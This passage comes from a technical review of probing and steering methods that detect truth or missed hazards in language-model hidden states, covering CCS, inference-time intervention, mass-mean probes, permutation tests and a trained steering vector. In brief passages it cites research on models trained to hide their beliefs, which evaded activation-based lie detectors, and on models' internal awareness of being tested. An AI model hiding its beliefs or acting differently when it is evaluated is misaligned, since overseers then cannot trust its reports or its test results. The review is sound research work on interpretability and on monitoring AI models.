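Cross-validation removes the bias by building the vector from some cases and testing it on others. In the triage study, five folds would mean computing the vector from 52 true positives and about 63 false negatives, scoring the remaining 13 and 16, and repeating until every case has been scored. This needs almost no computation, because the hidden states stay the same and each fold requires only two new averages and a subtraction.

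In the six-case example, a simple version is to leave out one true positive and one false negative, compute the vector from the other four cases, and check whether it ranks the two left-out cases correctly. It does so for eight of the nine possible pairs, again failing only on 4.2 against 5.6, so the held-out AUROC is still 8/9. With only two dimensions, the vector has little room to fit peculiarities of the data.

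Every choice that uses the labels must use only the training folds. Guo and colleagues did this when they picked one attention head (a part of a layer's attention step) per layer by its AUROC on the training data. When they picked a setting by its held-out AUROC, they labelled the result a best case. The triage study mostly avoids this problem because its choice of layer came from the hazard probe.

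*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) gives an example of how AUROC can drop when a direction is scored on answers that weren't used to compute it. Marín used TruthfulQA, a benchmark that pairs a truthful and a false answer to each of 817 questions, and sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a separate model that represent whole texts. The direction was the average displacement from a question to its truthful answer. It separated truthful from false answers with an AUROC of 0.579 (95% interval 0.551 to 0.607) when scored on the same answers used to compute it. With five-fold cross-validation, the AUROC fell to 0.535 (0.473 to 0.600), which removed more than half of its margin above 0.5 and left it statistically indistinguishable from chance.

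Marín attributes the 0.044 drop to leakage, but part of it may be noise. The intervals overlap, and the second is more than twice as wide as the first. Each truthful answer also contributes only 1/817 of the average, so it should have little influence on its own score. In the triage study, each true positive influences its own score more than ten times as strongly, but the two methods differ too much to estimate the size of the bias there from this drop.

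### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates how often randomly assigned labels would give a result at least as good as the real one. For the TSV, the researcher would shuffle the labels "reported" and "missed" among the 144 hazards, recompute the vector, score the cases and record the AUROC, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The real AUROC should be higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones. The comparison is fair because the shuffled AUROCs are inflated in the same way as the real one, though the test doesn't remove that inflation as cross-validation does.

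The example is small enough to try every division. Six cases can form two groups of three in ten ways. Recomputing the vector each time gives these AUROCs:

| AUROC | Number of divisions |
| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.78 | 2 |
| 0.89 (the real division) | 1 |
| 1.00 | 1 |

The average AUROC is 0.72, far above the 0.5 one might take as the baseline. Two of the ten divisions, including the real one, score at least 8/9, so the p-value is 0.2 and these six cases are not evidence of separation.

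The researcher must recompute the scores after each shuffle. If the old scores are kept, the shuffled AUROCs average exactly 0.5, because those scores were not fitted to the shuffled labels. In the example, this shortcut halves the p-value to 0.1. On the triage data, it could make a vector that fits mostly noise look highly significant.

Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, are unusually open about this problem. They build a vector the same way as the mean-difference TSV, but use it to separate programs that pass their tests from programs that fail, in models that write code by gradually filling in masked text. They compute their scores on held-out data, but their permutation test keeps the fitted scores fixed, and their bootstrap counts a problem once even if it draws the problem twice. They also report the best layer without testing that choice on separate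 data. They therefore claim no statistical significance and compare only the AUROCs. The highest is 0.842, for DiffuCoder-7B, from 95 attempts at 19 problems.

Choosing the best of many layers raises the AUROC expected by chance above 0.5, even when the scores are held out. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) repeated the whole procedure with shuffled labels, including the layer search, and found an average AUROC of 0.588.

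*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows most clearly how much the baseline matters in practice. Noël re-examined published difference-of-means directions for evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation of whether a prompt is a test or ordinary use. The published measure is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. Noël rebuilt the directions with shuffled labels for four models and two prompt formats, and these meaningless directions scored 70% to 116% of the published values. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published value was 0.190, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.69, while shuffled labels gave 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other.

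The cause there differs from the one suspected in the triage study. The researchers built the directions on one set of prompts and scored them on another, so no case influenced its own score. Taking the maximum over layers and ignoring the sign both raise the measure, and the test prompts differ so much from the ordinary ones that many arbitrary directions separate the two. A permutation test that repeats the full procedure accounts for all of these effects, and nobody has to identify them first.

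### When a held-out score is right for the wrong reason

Cross-validation and permutation tests can establish that a difference between the groups is real and carries over to similar cases, but the difference may be in something nobody meant to measure. In Noël's data, a classifier using only which words a prompt contained distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with a held-out AUROC of 0.993. Similarly, Marín's logistic regression on the embeddings of TruthfulQA answers had a held-out AUROC of 0.731. He attributes this to style, since the truthful answers are longer and more hedged than the false ones.

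Miglani and colleagues control for one such confounder by comparing only attempts at the same programming problem. Their AUROC is the probability that a passing attempt scores higher than a failing attempt at the same problem, averaged over problems, so a direction can't raise its AUROC just by separating easy problems from hard ones. They also compare each direction with a much simpler signal, the model's confidence in its output. For DiffuCoder, the direction has an AUROC of 0.842, against 0.838 for the best confidence measure. For Qwen2.5-Coder, confidence does slightly better than the direction, with 0.703 against 0.677.

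Basu and colleagues report no simple baseline for the TSV, such as message length or the probability that Qwen assigns to its own answer. Comparing reported and missed hazards within each category would also be informative, because the vector could not then raise its AUROC by recognising the subject of a message. This comparison would be rough because the categories are small. Even if Qwen had missed half of the hazards in every category, there would be at most 308 pairs of a reported and a missed hazard from the same category, compared with the 5,135 pairs behind the published AUROC.

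## The truth directions of Burns, Li, and Marks and Tegmark

The triage study rests on the idea that a model's hidden states can contain information about what is true that is missing from its answers. Basu and colleagues cite three earlier papers for this. Burns, Ye and colleagues looked for a truth direction without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (December 2022). Li and colleagues introduced a method in June 2023 that shifts a model's activations towards truthful answers during generation. In October 2023, Marks and Tegmark studied simple factual statements and tested whether one direction works for several kinds of statement. All three papers compare true text with false text, which the mean-difference TSV doesn't do.

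### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues wanted a method for questions whose answers people can't check. If human raters reward answers that look right, a model can learn to make errors that the raters don't notice, and labels from the same raters would contain the same errors. Instead of labels, the method Burns and colleagues developed, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

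They first turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both texts, and they record the hidden state φ of the last token, usually at the last layer. The two states should differ for two reasons: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, they subtract the average of all "Yes" states, μ⁺, from each "Yes" state, and the average of all "No" states, μ⁻, from each "No" state:

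φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

Consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

Confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.5 satisfies it. The confidence loss penalises that probe because it is low only when one of the two probabilities is close to 0. The confidence loss alone would not be enough, since it is also zero for a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.

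Suppose hidden states have two numbers, the "Yes" states average (4, 1), and the "No" states average (1, 1). The question about cats produces the states (5, 3) for "Yes" and (1, 0) for "No". Normalisation subtracts the averages, which leaves (1, 2) and (0, −1). With θ = (0, 1) and b = 0, the probabilities are σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(−1) = 0.27. The consistency loss is (0.88 − 0.73)² = 0.022, the confidence loss is 0.27² = 0.072, and the total is 0.095. To answer the question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives (0.88 + 0.73)/2 = 0.81. This is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes".

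The losses don't determine which end of the direction means "true". With θ = (0, −1), the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.73, the answer is "No", and the total loss is 0.037. This wrong answer has the lower loss because the confidence loss depends on how close the smaller probability is to 0, not on how close the larger one is to 1. Burns and colleagues describe a way to determine the sign without labels, but in their evaluation they report the better of the two readings on each test set. This helps CCS slightly, since random answers to 400 test questions would score about 52% by this rule instead of 50%.

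Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which covered film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared it with zero-shot answering, in which the model reads the question without solved examples and the answer it gives the higher probability is taken as its choice. The calibrated version of zero-shot answering moves the threshold so that each answer is chosen half the time.

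| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression with labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 60.1% | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 68.6% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 53.2% | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 55.4% | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 87.9% | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Average without T0 | 62.8% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

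The abstract reports that CCS leads by 4 points across six models, but the average covers only five. Burns and colleagues left out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. That is a fair reason, though including T0 would cut the lead to 1.2 points. Most of the lead comes from T5, and the other four models average a gain of under two points. GPT-J is the only one of the six that, like Qwen, is a decoder that predicts the next token. On GPT-J, CCS is 5.7 points more accurate than the model's own answers but 16 points less accurate than a probe trained with labels.

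CCS was also less sensitive to wording. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answers.

One test used a prefix of wrongly answered questions, meant to induce further wrong answers. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's hidden states seem to have remained accurate while its answers got worse. However, Burns and colleagues add in a footnote that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may simply have done badly on an unfamiliar kind of prompt. The result held for CCS on the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that processes the question, but on the decoder, which writes the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

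Burns and colleagues did not test their method on models that lie because they knew of no suitable test, but they suggested lie detection as a future stress test. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built such a test with 13 models trained to hide beliefs, and verified those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that can be read in the reasoning. Cooney tested two activation probes but not CCS, so the results are only indirect evidence about CCS.

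### Objections to contrast-consistent search

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the consistency conditions of Burns and colleagues, who had argued that few features other than truth would. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text a probability of 0 whenever the question has an even number of words, and the reverse whenever the number is odd. Both losses are then zero, although the answers have nothing to do with truth.

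Their second theorem shows that any trained probe can be changed to give any list of answers without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the list, they replace p with 1 − p for both texts in the pair. The theorem uses a corrected confidence loss, the square of the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). With this correction, the two opposite probes in the cat example both have a loss of 0.037.

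Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems prove only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. To address this experimentally, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, and many of them perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

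Both texts in a contrast pair end with the same added word, so a direction that represented only the word would give both the same probability, and the averaged answer would always be 0.5. To sort the prompts by word, the probe needs a direction for the combination of word and label, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". Chinchilla's hidden states evidently contain such a direction, prominent enough for CCS to find.

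A second experiment added a more natural distraction, an opinion on each review from a character called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only detect whether the label repeats Alice's word, which would produce the same results. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only when the opinion was repeated several times.

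In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who answers wrongly whenever a text is about a company, but it never gave her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers on companies while doing well on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, mostly gave the correct answers.

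PCA also helps explain what CCS does. Applied to the differences between the normalised states in each pair, PCA finds the axis along which they vary most, without using consistency or confidence. In Burns and colleagues' results, this method averaged 70.1% accuracy, only 1.1 points below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues likewise found that the two methods agreed on more questions than their accuracies alone would predict. Most of CCS's accuracy therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs, and the direction it finds is whatever differs most within them, which in a clean dataset may well be truth.

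According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns replies that a model may have only a few truth-like features, so a researcher could list them all and identify the model's own knowledge. They doubt that there are so few, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Neither side has counted such features. Researchers would also need a way to recognise which feature represents the model's own knowledge, which is the problem CCS was supposed to solve.

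Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had raised a related objection in June in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They tested CCS and a method by Azaria and Mitchell, which trains small neural networks on labelled true and false statements, and concluded that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". On layer 52 of LLaMA 30b, Azaria and Mitchell's probes, when trained on other subjects, correctly classified 81.0% of scientific statements but only 37.3% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that ignored "not" entirely would correctly classify about 19% of the negated statements, so these probes partly ignored it.

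Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to 60.1%. Levinstein and Herrmann infer that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in ordinary statements but not in negated ones. Labels rule out features unrelated to truth in the training data, such as a random "Banana", but not features that happen to match truth there, so they don't solve the problem that Farquhar and colleagues describe.

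### Inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a truth direction affects what a model writes. Their method, inference-time intervention (ITI), acts on individual attention heads. Each head outputs a short list of numbers, which the layer converts and adds to the residual stream. Their main model, LLaMA-7B, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads.

The method has four steps:

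1. Run the model on 5,918 pairs of a question and an answer from TruthfulQA, each labelled truthful or false, and record every head's output at the last token.
2. Train a linear probe for each head on four fifths of the pairs and rank the heads by their accuracy on the remaining fifth.
3. Keep the best 48 heads. For each, compute the direction θ from the average output for false answers to the average for truthful ones, and the standard deviation σ of the outputs along it.
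4. While the model writes, add α × σ × θ to the output of each chosen head at every new token, with α = 15.

If a head has θ = (0.6, 0.8) and σ = 0.2, step 4 adds 15 × 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) to its output. Scaling by σ gives a larger shift to heads whose outputs vary more.

A probe on the best head, the 18th in layer 14, classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly. Calling every answer false would score about 56%, because TruthfulQA has on average 4.1 false answers and 3.2 truthful ones per question, though Li and colleagues give 50% as the baseline for guessing. A second probe, restricted to directions perpendicular to the first, also did better than chance, so the head's information about truth is not confined to a single direction.

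If the scores are normally distributed, 83.3% accuracy implies that the truthful and false averages are about 1.4 standard deviations apart. A shift of 15 standard deviations is more than ten times that distance, and it moves the head's output far beyond what truthful answers normally produce.

TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Li and colleagues used two fine-tuned GPT-3 models to judge whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. They multiplied the two scores because a model could get a perfect truth score by replying "I have no comment" to everything.

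| Model and method | True × informative | True | Multiple choice | Cross-entropy on web text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% | 2.16 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 36.1% | 47.1% | 24.2% | 2.10 |
| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 43.5% | 49.1% | 25.9% | 2.48 |
| LLaMA-7B, solved examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% | – |
| LLaMA-7B, solved examples and ITI | 51.4% | 53.5% | 32.5% | – |
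| Alpaca | 32.5% | 32.7% | 27.8% | 2.56 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 65.1% | 66.6% | 31.9% | 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 55.6% | 33.3% | 2.63 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 74.0% | 88.6% | 38.9% | 3.36 |

The abstract says that ITI raised Alpaca's truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%, but these scores combine truthfulness with informativeness. Truthfulness alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. The distinction hardly matters for Alpaca, but it matters for Vicuna, whose informativeness fell from 93% to 84% with ITI (the combined score divided by the truth score).

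The gains for LLaMA-7B are less impressive. Putting solved examples in the prompt worked better than ITI, and adding ITI to those examples raised the combined score by only 1.9 points. Multiple-choice accuracy, which depends on whether the truthful option has the highest probability, rose by 0.2 points, while the share of written answers that were true rose by 17.5 points. More cautious answers probably explain some of that increase, but at most about half, since the share of uninformative answers rose from about 3% to 11%.

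The last column of the table measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. An increase of 0.36 for Alpaca means that its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, rises by about 43%, while Vicuna's doubles. The method needs almost no extra computation because it adds the same vector at every step, and a developer can build that vector permanently into the model.

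Li and colleagues also compared directions for steering LLaMA-7B, each at its best strength. The difference of means raised the combined score by 11.8 points, the linear probe's weights by 4.3, a CCS direction by 2.9 and a random direction by 0.7. This result is the most relevant to the triage study because it supports steering with a difference of means rather than with the direction that classifies best. By their measure, though, the difference of means also changed the model's predictions about four times as much as the probe weights did, so the interventions weren't equally strong.

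Li et al. tested the directions they found with TruthfulQA on three other benchmarks without adjustment. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. These gains are modest, but they make it less likely that ITI only makes the model imitate the style of TruthfulQA answers.

Li and colleagues describe "a full 40% difference" between what a probe can classify and what LLaMA-7B answers correctly, but their own figures give a gap of 51.7 points. The best head's accuracy was 83.3%, and 31.6% of the model's answers were true. Neither gap measures hidden knowledge well, because the probe only has to sort a given answer into one of two groups, while the model has to write an answer to a question designed to mislead. Basu and colleagues' gap of 53 points has a similar weakness.

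### Mass-mean probing

Marks and Tegmark responded to these disputes by simplifying the data. They built sets of short statements that are clearly true or false and that their models very probably represent correctly, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four". Each set has a fixed template and topic, and several have an opposite set, made by adding "not" or replacing "larger" with "smaller". A direction that separates true from false statements in all these sets is unlikely to depend on a particular topic or sentence form.

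Marks and Tegmark chose which hidden states to study by patching, or replacing one hidden state with the state from a different input. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" to label TRUE or FALSE, then replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from the true statement "The city of Toronto is in Canada". Replacing states above the city's name changed the label, as expected, but so did replacing states above the end of the sentence and its full stop. The full stop has no meaning of its own, so its state seems to hold a summary of the statement. Most of their later work on this model uses the full stop's state at layer 15.

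Their mass-mean probe starts from θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, the difference between the averages of true and false statements. After centring the data, they use one of two formulas:

For a new dataset: p(x) = σ(θ · x)

For new cases from the same dataset: p(x) = σ(θ · Σ⁻¹x)

The second formula applies the covariance correction of Fisher's discriminant, which can change whether the probe classifies a statement as true or false. In the earlier six-case example, θ was (3, 4) and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gave (0, 0.8). For a centred state of (2, −1), the first formula gives σ(6 − 4) = 0.88 and the second gives σ(−0.8) = 0.31. The correction depends on how the components of the states vary together, which may differ between datasets, so Marks and Tegmark leave it out when they apply a probe to a different dataset.

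The probes transferred well in the larger models, LLaMA-2-13B and 70B. Mass-mean, logistic regression and CCS probes trained only on statements comparing two numbers all classified over 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary correctly. Later researchers have tested transfer between much less similar tasks.

In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false "larger than" statements separated along the opposite direction from true and false "smaller than" statements, so a probe trained on one kind would be wrong about the other. In the larger 70B model, both kinds separated along the same direction. A similar change occurred across the layers of the 13B model for statements about cities and their negations, whose directions were opposite in early layers, perpendicular in middle layers, and the same in later layers.

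Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated both in "Beijing is in China", which is true, and in "Beijing is not in China", which is false. Training a direction on both kinds of statement cancels the association and leaves truth. This partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann. The negation failures they report are real, but including opposite statements in the training data reduces them, and so does using a larger model.

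Truth could also be confused with probability, since true sentences are usually more probable. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and the probability of the text was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish vocabulary, but −0.63 and −0.89 for their negations. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation was negative, so the truth probes must depend on more than probability.

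### Turning false statements into true ones

For a causal test, Marks and Tegmark gave the model two labelled examples about Spanish words and then a new statement to label. They recorded P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), added θ to the hidden states near the end of each false statement, and recorded it again. The result is a normalised indirect effect:

Effect = (false statements after the shift − false statements before) / (true statements − false statements before)

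Suppose that the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and that adding θ raises the false average to 0.59. The effect is then 1.19/1.4 = 0.85. At an effect of 1, the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones. Marks and Tegmark also ran the reverse experiment, subtracting θ from the model's activations on true statements.

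| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
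| Larger and smaller numbers | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Mass-mean directions come first in 14 of 16 comparisons on the truth datasets, so the claim that they win in seven eighths of the conditions is correct for those datasets. Both exceptions are attempts to make the 70B model treat true statements as false using directions from the cities dataset. The methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so classification accuracy did not predict how strongly a direction affects the output.

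Some of the mass-mean advantage could come from using a longer shift. Marks and Tegmark scale each probe's vector so that adding it to the average false statement gives the same score on that probe as the average true statement. For mass-mean probing, this vector is the whole difference between the two averages. For any other direction, its length is that of the difference multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the direction and the difference, which is always shorter. In the six-case example, the mass-mean shift would have a length of 5 and the logistic regression shift a length of 2.9. Comparing shifts of equal length would show how much of the advantage comes from this scaling.

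The last row of the table is another reason for caution. A mass-mean direction from likely and unlikely text, which contains no factual statements, had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13B model, compared with 0.26 for the direction from number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements they used for the test. If so, these interventions can't fully separate truth from probability. The negated Spanish statements, where the correlation is strongly negative, would have been a harder test.

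Marks and Tegmark also say that they can't use their statements to distinguish truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed", and that they studied only the LLaMA-2 family. Even so, their transfer results and interventions together are the strongest evidence in the three papers that a direction related to truth exists and influences a model's output.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers one explanation for why a linear truth direction might arise, based on a simplified transformer. Suppose the model adds the vector for the word it predicts to the vector for the word that actually appears, then appends a constant 1. If the two possible words are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a true statement gives (2, 0, 1) or (0, 2, 1) and a false one gives (1, 1, 1). No linear classifier can separate the true statements from the false ones, because the false point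 is exactly halfway between the two true points.

But transformers also rescale their hidden states. Dividing each vector by its length turns the constant into 0.45 for true statements and 0.58 for false ones, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. In this example, the truth direction measures whether the text agrees with what the model predicted. That would fit the results on simple facts, but if the model's predictions were wrong, its truth direction would be wrong too.

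### True content and right answers

In all three papers, the model reads a text whose claim is true or false regardless of what the model does. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" belongs in the false group for any model. Basu and colleagues instead grouped their cases by what Qwen had answered, so a different model would have produced different groups from the same messages.

The prompts used to compute the TSV also don't state whether the message contains a hazard. Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude correct question answering from their definition of truth, and by that definition the triage cases have no truth value. The statement "this message contains a hazard" is true for all 144 cases. If Qwen represented it as true, a direction that recorded only this fact would have the same value in both groups, and the subtraction that produces the TSV would cancel it. The TSV can pick up how strongly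 Qwen represents the hazard only if that strength differs between the hazards it reported and those it missed.

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) is a closer parallel. It builds steering vectors from TruthfulQA and TriviaQA questions and, like the triage study, groups the questions by whether the model answered them correctly. Such a vector could reflect how difficult or familiar the questions are as easily as truth.

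Basu and colleagues therefore take the difference of means from Li and colleagues, but apply it to a different contrast and at a different place in the model. To find a truth direction in the earlier papers' sense, a researcher could add "This patient needs urgent care: Yes" and "This patient needs urgent care: No" to each message, and compare the true versions with the false ones. This would require the physicians' labels but no keyword rule. Results from steering with the TSV can't count for or against the earlier truth directions without evidence that the vectors are related.

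| | Burns and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Marks and Tegmark | Basu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast | "Yes" and "No" answers to the same question | Truthful and false answers written for a benchmark | True and false factual statements | Real hazards that the model reported and real hazards that it missed |
| Labels | None in training; test labels fix the sign | Truth labels from TruthfulQA | Known facts | Physicians' hazard labels and a keyword rule applied to the model's answers |
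| How the direction is found | Probe trained on two losses | Difference of means for each head | Difference of means | Difference of means |
| Tokens | Last token of question and answer | Last token of question and answer | Full stop at the end of the statement | Average over all input tokens |
| Layer or head | Usually the last layer | 48 attention heads | Layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B | Layer 23 of Qwen 2.5 7B |
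| Test | Accuracy on held-out questions and other datasets | Truthfulness of answers to held-out questions; three other benchmarks | Accuracy on other datasets; change in TRUE and FALSE labels after a shift | AUROC and Cohen's d, probably on the same cases; hazards corrected by steering |

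## The trained vector that bears the same name

Park and colleagues presented the trained TSV in July 2025, before the triage study. They argue that training to predict the next token rewards fluent text more than accurate text, so a model's last-layer hidden states for truthful and hallucinated answers overlap. They train a vector that changes those states to separate the two groups, rather than searching the unchanged states for a direction that separates them.

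### Adding one vector to every token

The model first answers a question without the vector. It then processes the question and answer together, and the method adds the same vector v to the hidden state of every token at one early or middle layer, with a steering strength of 5. The vector can't change the answer because the model has already generated it. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the vector has about 4,000 entries. The model's weights stay fixed, so removing the vector restores the original model for the next question.

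Adding the same vector to every state leaves the differences between states unchanged, so it does not separate them at that layer. The separation comes from the later layers, which are not linear. Suppose a truthful answer gives a value of −1, a hallucinated one gives −3, and a later layer replaces negative values with zero. Without the vector, both answers end up at 0. If the vector adds 2 to each value, they become 1 and −1, and the later layer turns these into 1 and 0 because only the truthful answer's value is now above zero.

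So v doesn't necessarily point from hallucinated answers towards truthful ones. A truthful answer may score no higher along v than a hallucinated one, and the method never computes these scores.

### Two prototypes at the last layer

The method takes the last token's state at the last layer, z, and divides it by its length to get r = z / ‖z‖, which keeps only the direction. This loses little information because the lengths vary little within a model. They are around 140 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 300 and 330 in Qwen2.5-7B.

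Each class has a prototype, a vector of length 1 that marks the centre of its cluster. With μ_T for truthful answers and μ_H for hallucinated ones, the probability that an answer is truthful is

p(truthful) = e^(κ μ_T · r) / (e^(κ μ_T · r) + e^(κ μ_H · r))

The formula follows from assuming that the vectors in each class have a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a normal distribution for vectors of length 1. The constant κ, which Park and colleagues set to 10, controls how tightly the vectors in each class cluster around its prototype.

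For example, suppose μ_T is (0, 1), μ_H is (1, 0), and a truthful answer has the last-layer state (4, 3). Then r is (0.8, 0.6), its dot products with μ_T and μ_H are 0.6 and 0.8, and p(truthful) is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁸), or 0.12. If a better v changes the state to (3, 4), p(truthful) rises to 0.88.

Training minimises the average of −log p for the correct class. In the example, this loss falls from 2.13 to 0.13. Each step adjusts v by gradient descent and then moves each prototype slightly towards the average r̄ of its class:

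μ ← normalise(0.99 μ + 0.01 r̄)

With two classes, the probability also equals σ(κ (μ_T − μ_H) · r), where σ is the logistic function used in linear probes. The last step is therefore an ordinary projection onto the direction μ_T − μ_H. Unlike a linear probe, the method also changes the states it projects.

### Pseudo-labels for unlabelled answers

The first phase of training uses only 32 or 64 labelled answers. A deployed model produces any number of unlabelled ones, so the second phase assigns pseudo-labels to some of them, which are guesses based on the model trained so far.

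The simplest guess would be the more probable class for each answer. However, a poorly calibrated detector could then label nearly everything truthful. Park and colleagues instead fix the share of each class in advance, using its share among the labelled answers, and look for the labels that fit the predicted probabilities best under that constraint. This is an optimal transport problem, in which a fixed amount of material has to reach fixed destinations at the lowest total cost. Here the cost of assigning an answer to class c is −log p(c). A small bonus for uncertain assignments makes the problem quick to solve, and the solution has the form

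q(c) ∝ b_c × p(c)²⁰

The weights b_c are the same for all answers, and the Sinkhorn algorithm adjusts them until the shares match their targets. Park and colleagues run it for only three rounds, so the solution is approximate.

Suppose there are four unlabelled answers, half of which should be truthful. The exact solution is as follows.

| Answer | Predicted probability of truthful | Pseudo-label (probability of truthful) | Uncertainty |
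| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.20 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.000 | 0.92 |

The detector rated all four answers as probably truthful, but the fixed share forces C and D to be labelled as hallucinations. The last column is the cross-entropy between the pseudo-label and the prediction, −Σ q(c) log p(c), which is large when the two disagree. The method adds the 128 answers with the lowest values to the labelled set and repeats the training. If it kept two answers here, it would keep A and B and leave out C and D, the two whose labels were forced.

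That probably explains why the assumed shares hardly matter. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.832 with equal shares, 0.843 with the true shares, and 0.842 with the shares from the labelled answers. The example also shows the risk that the selected answers all come from one class.

The selected pseudo-labels were 95.3% correct on TruthfulQA and 89.1% on TriviaQA. When Park and colleagues flipped labels on TruthfulQA until 25% were wrong, the AUROC fell to 0.813. The first phase alone reaches 0.809, so the second phase adds almost nothing at that error rate.

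### Detection results

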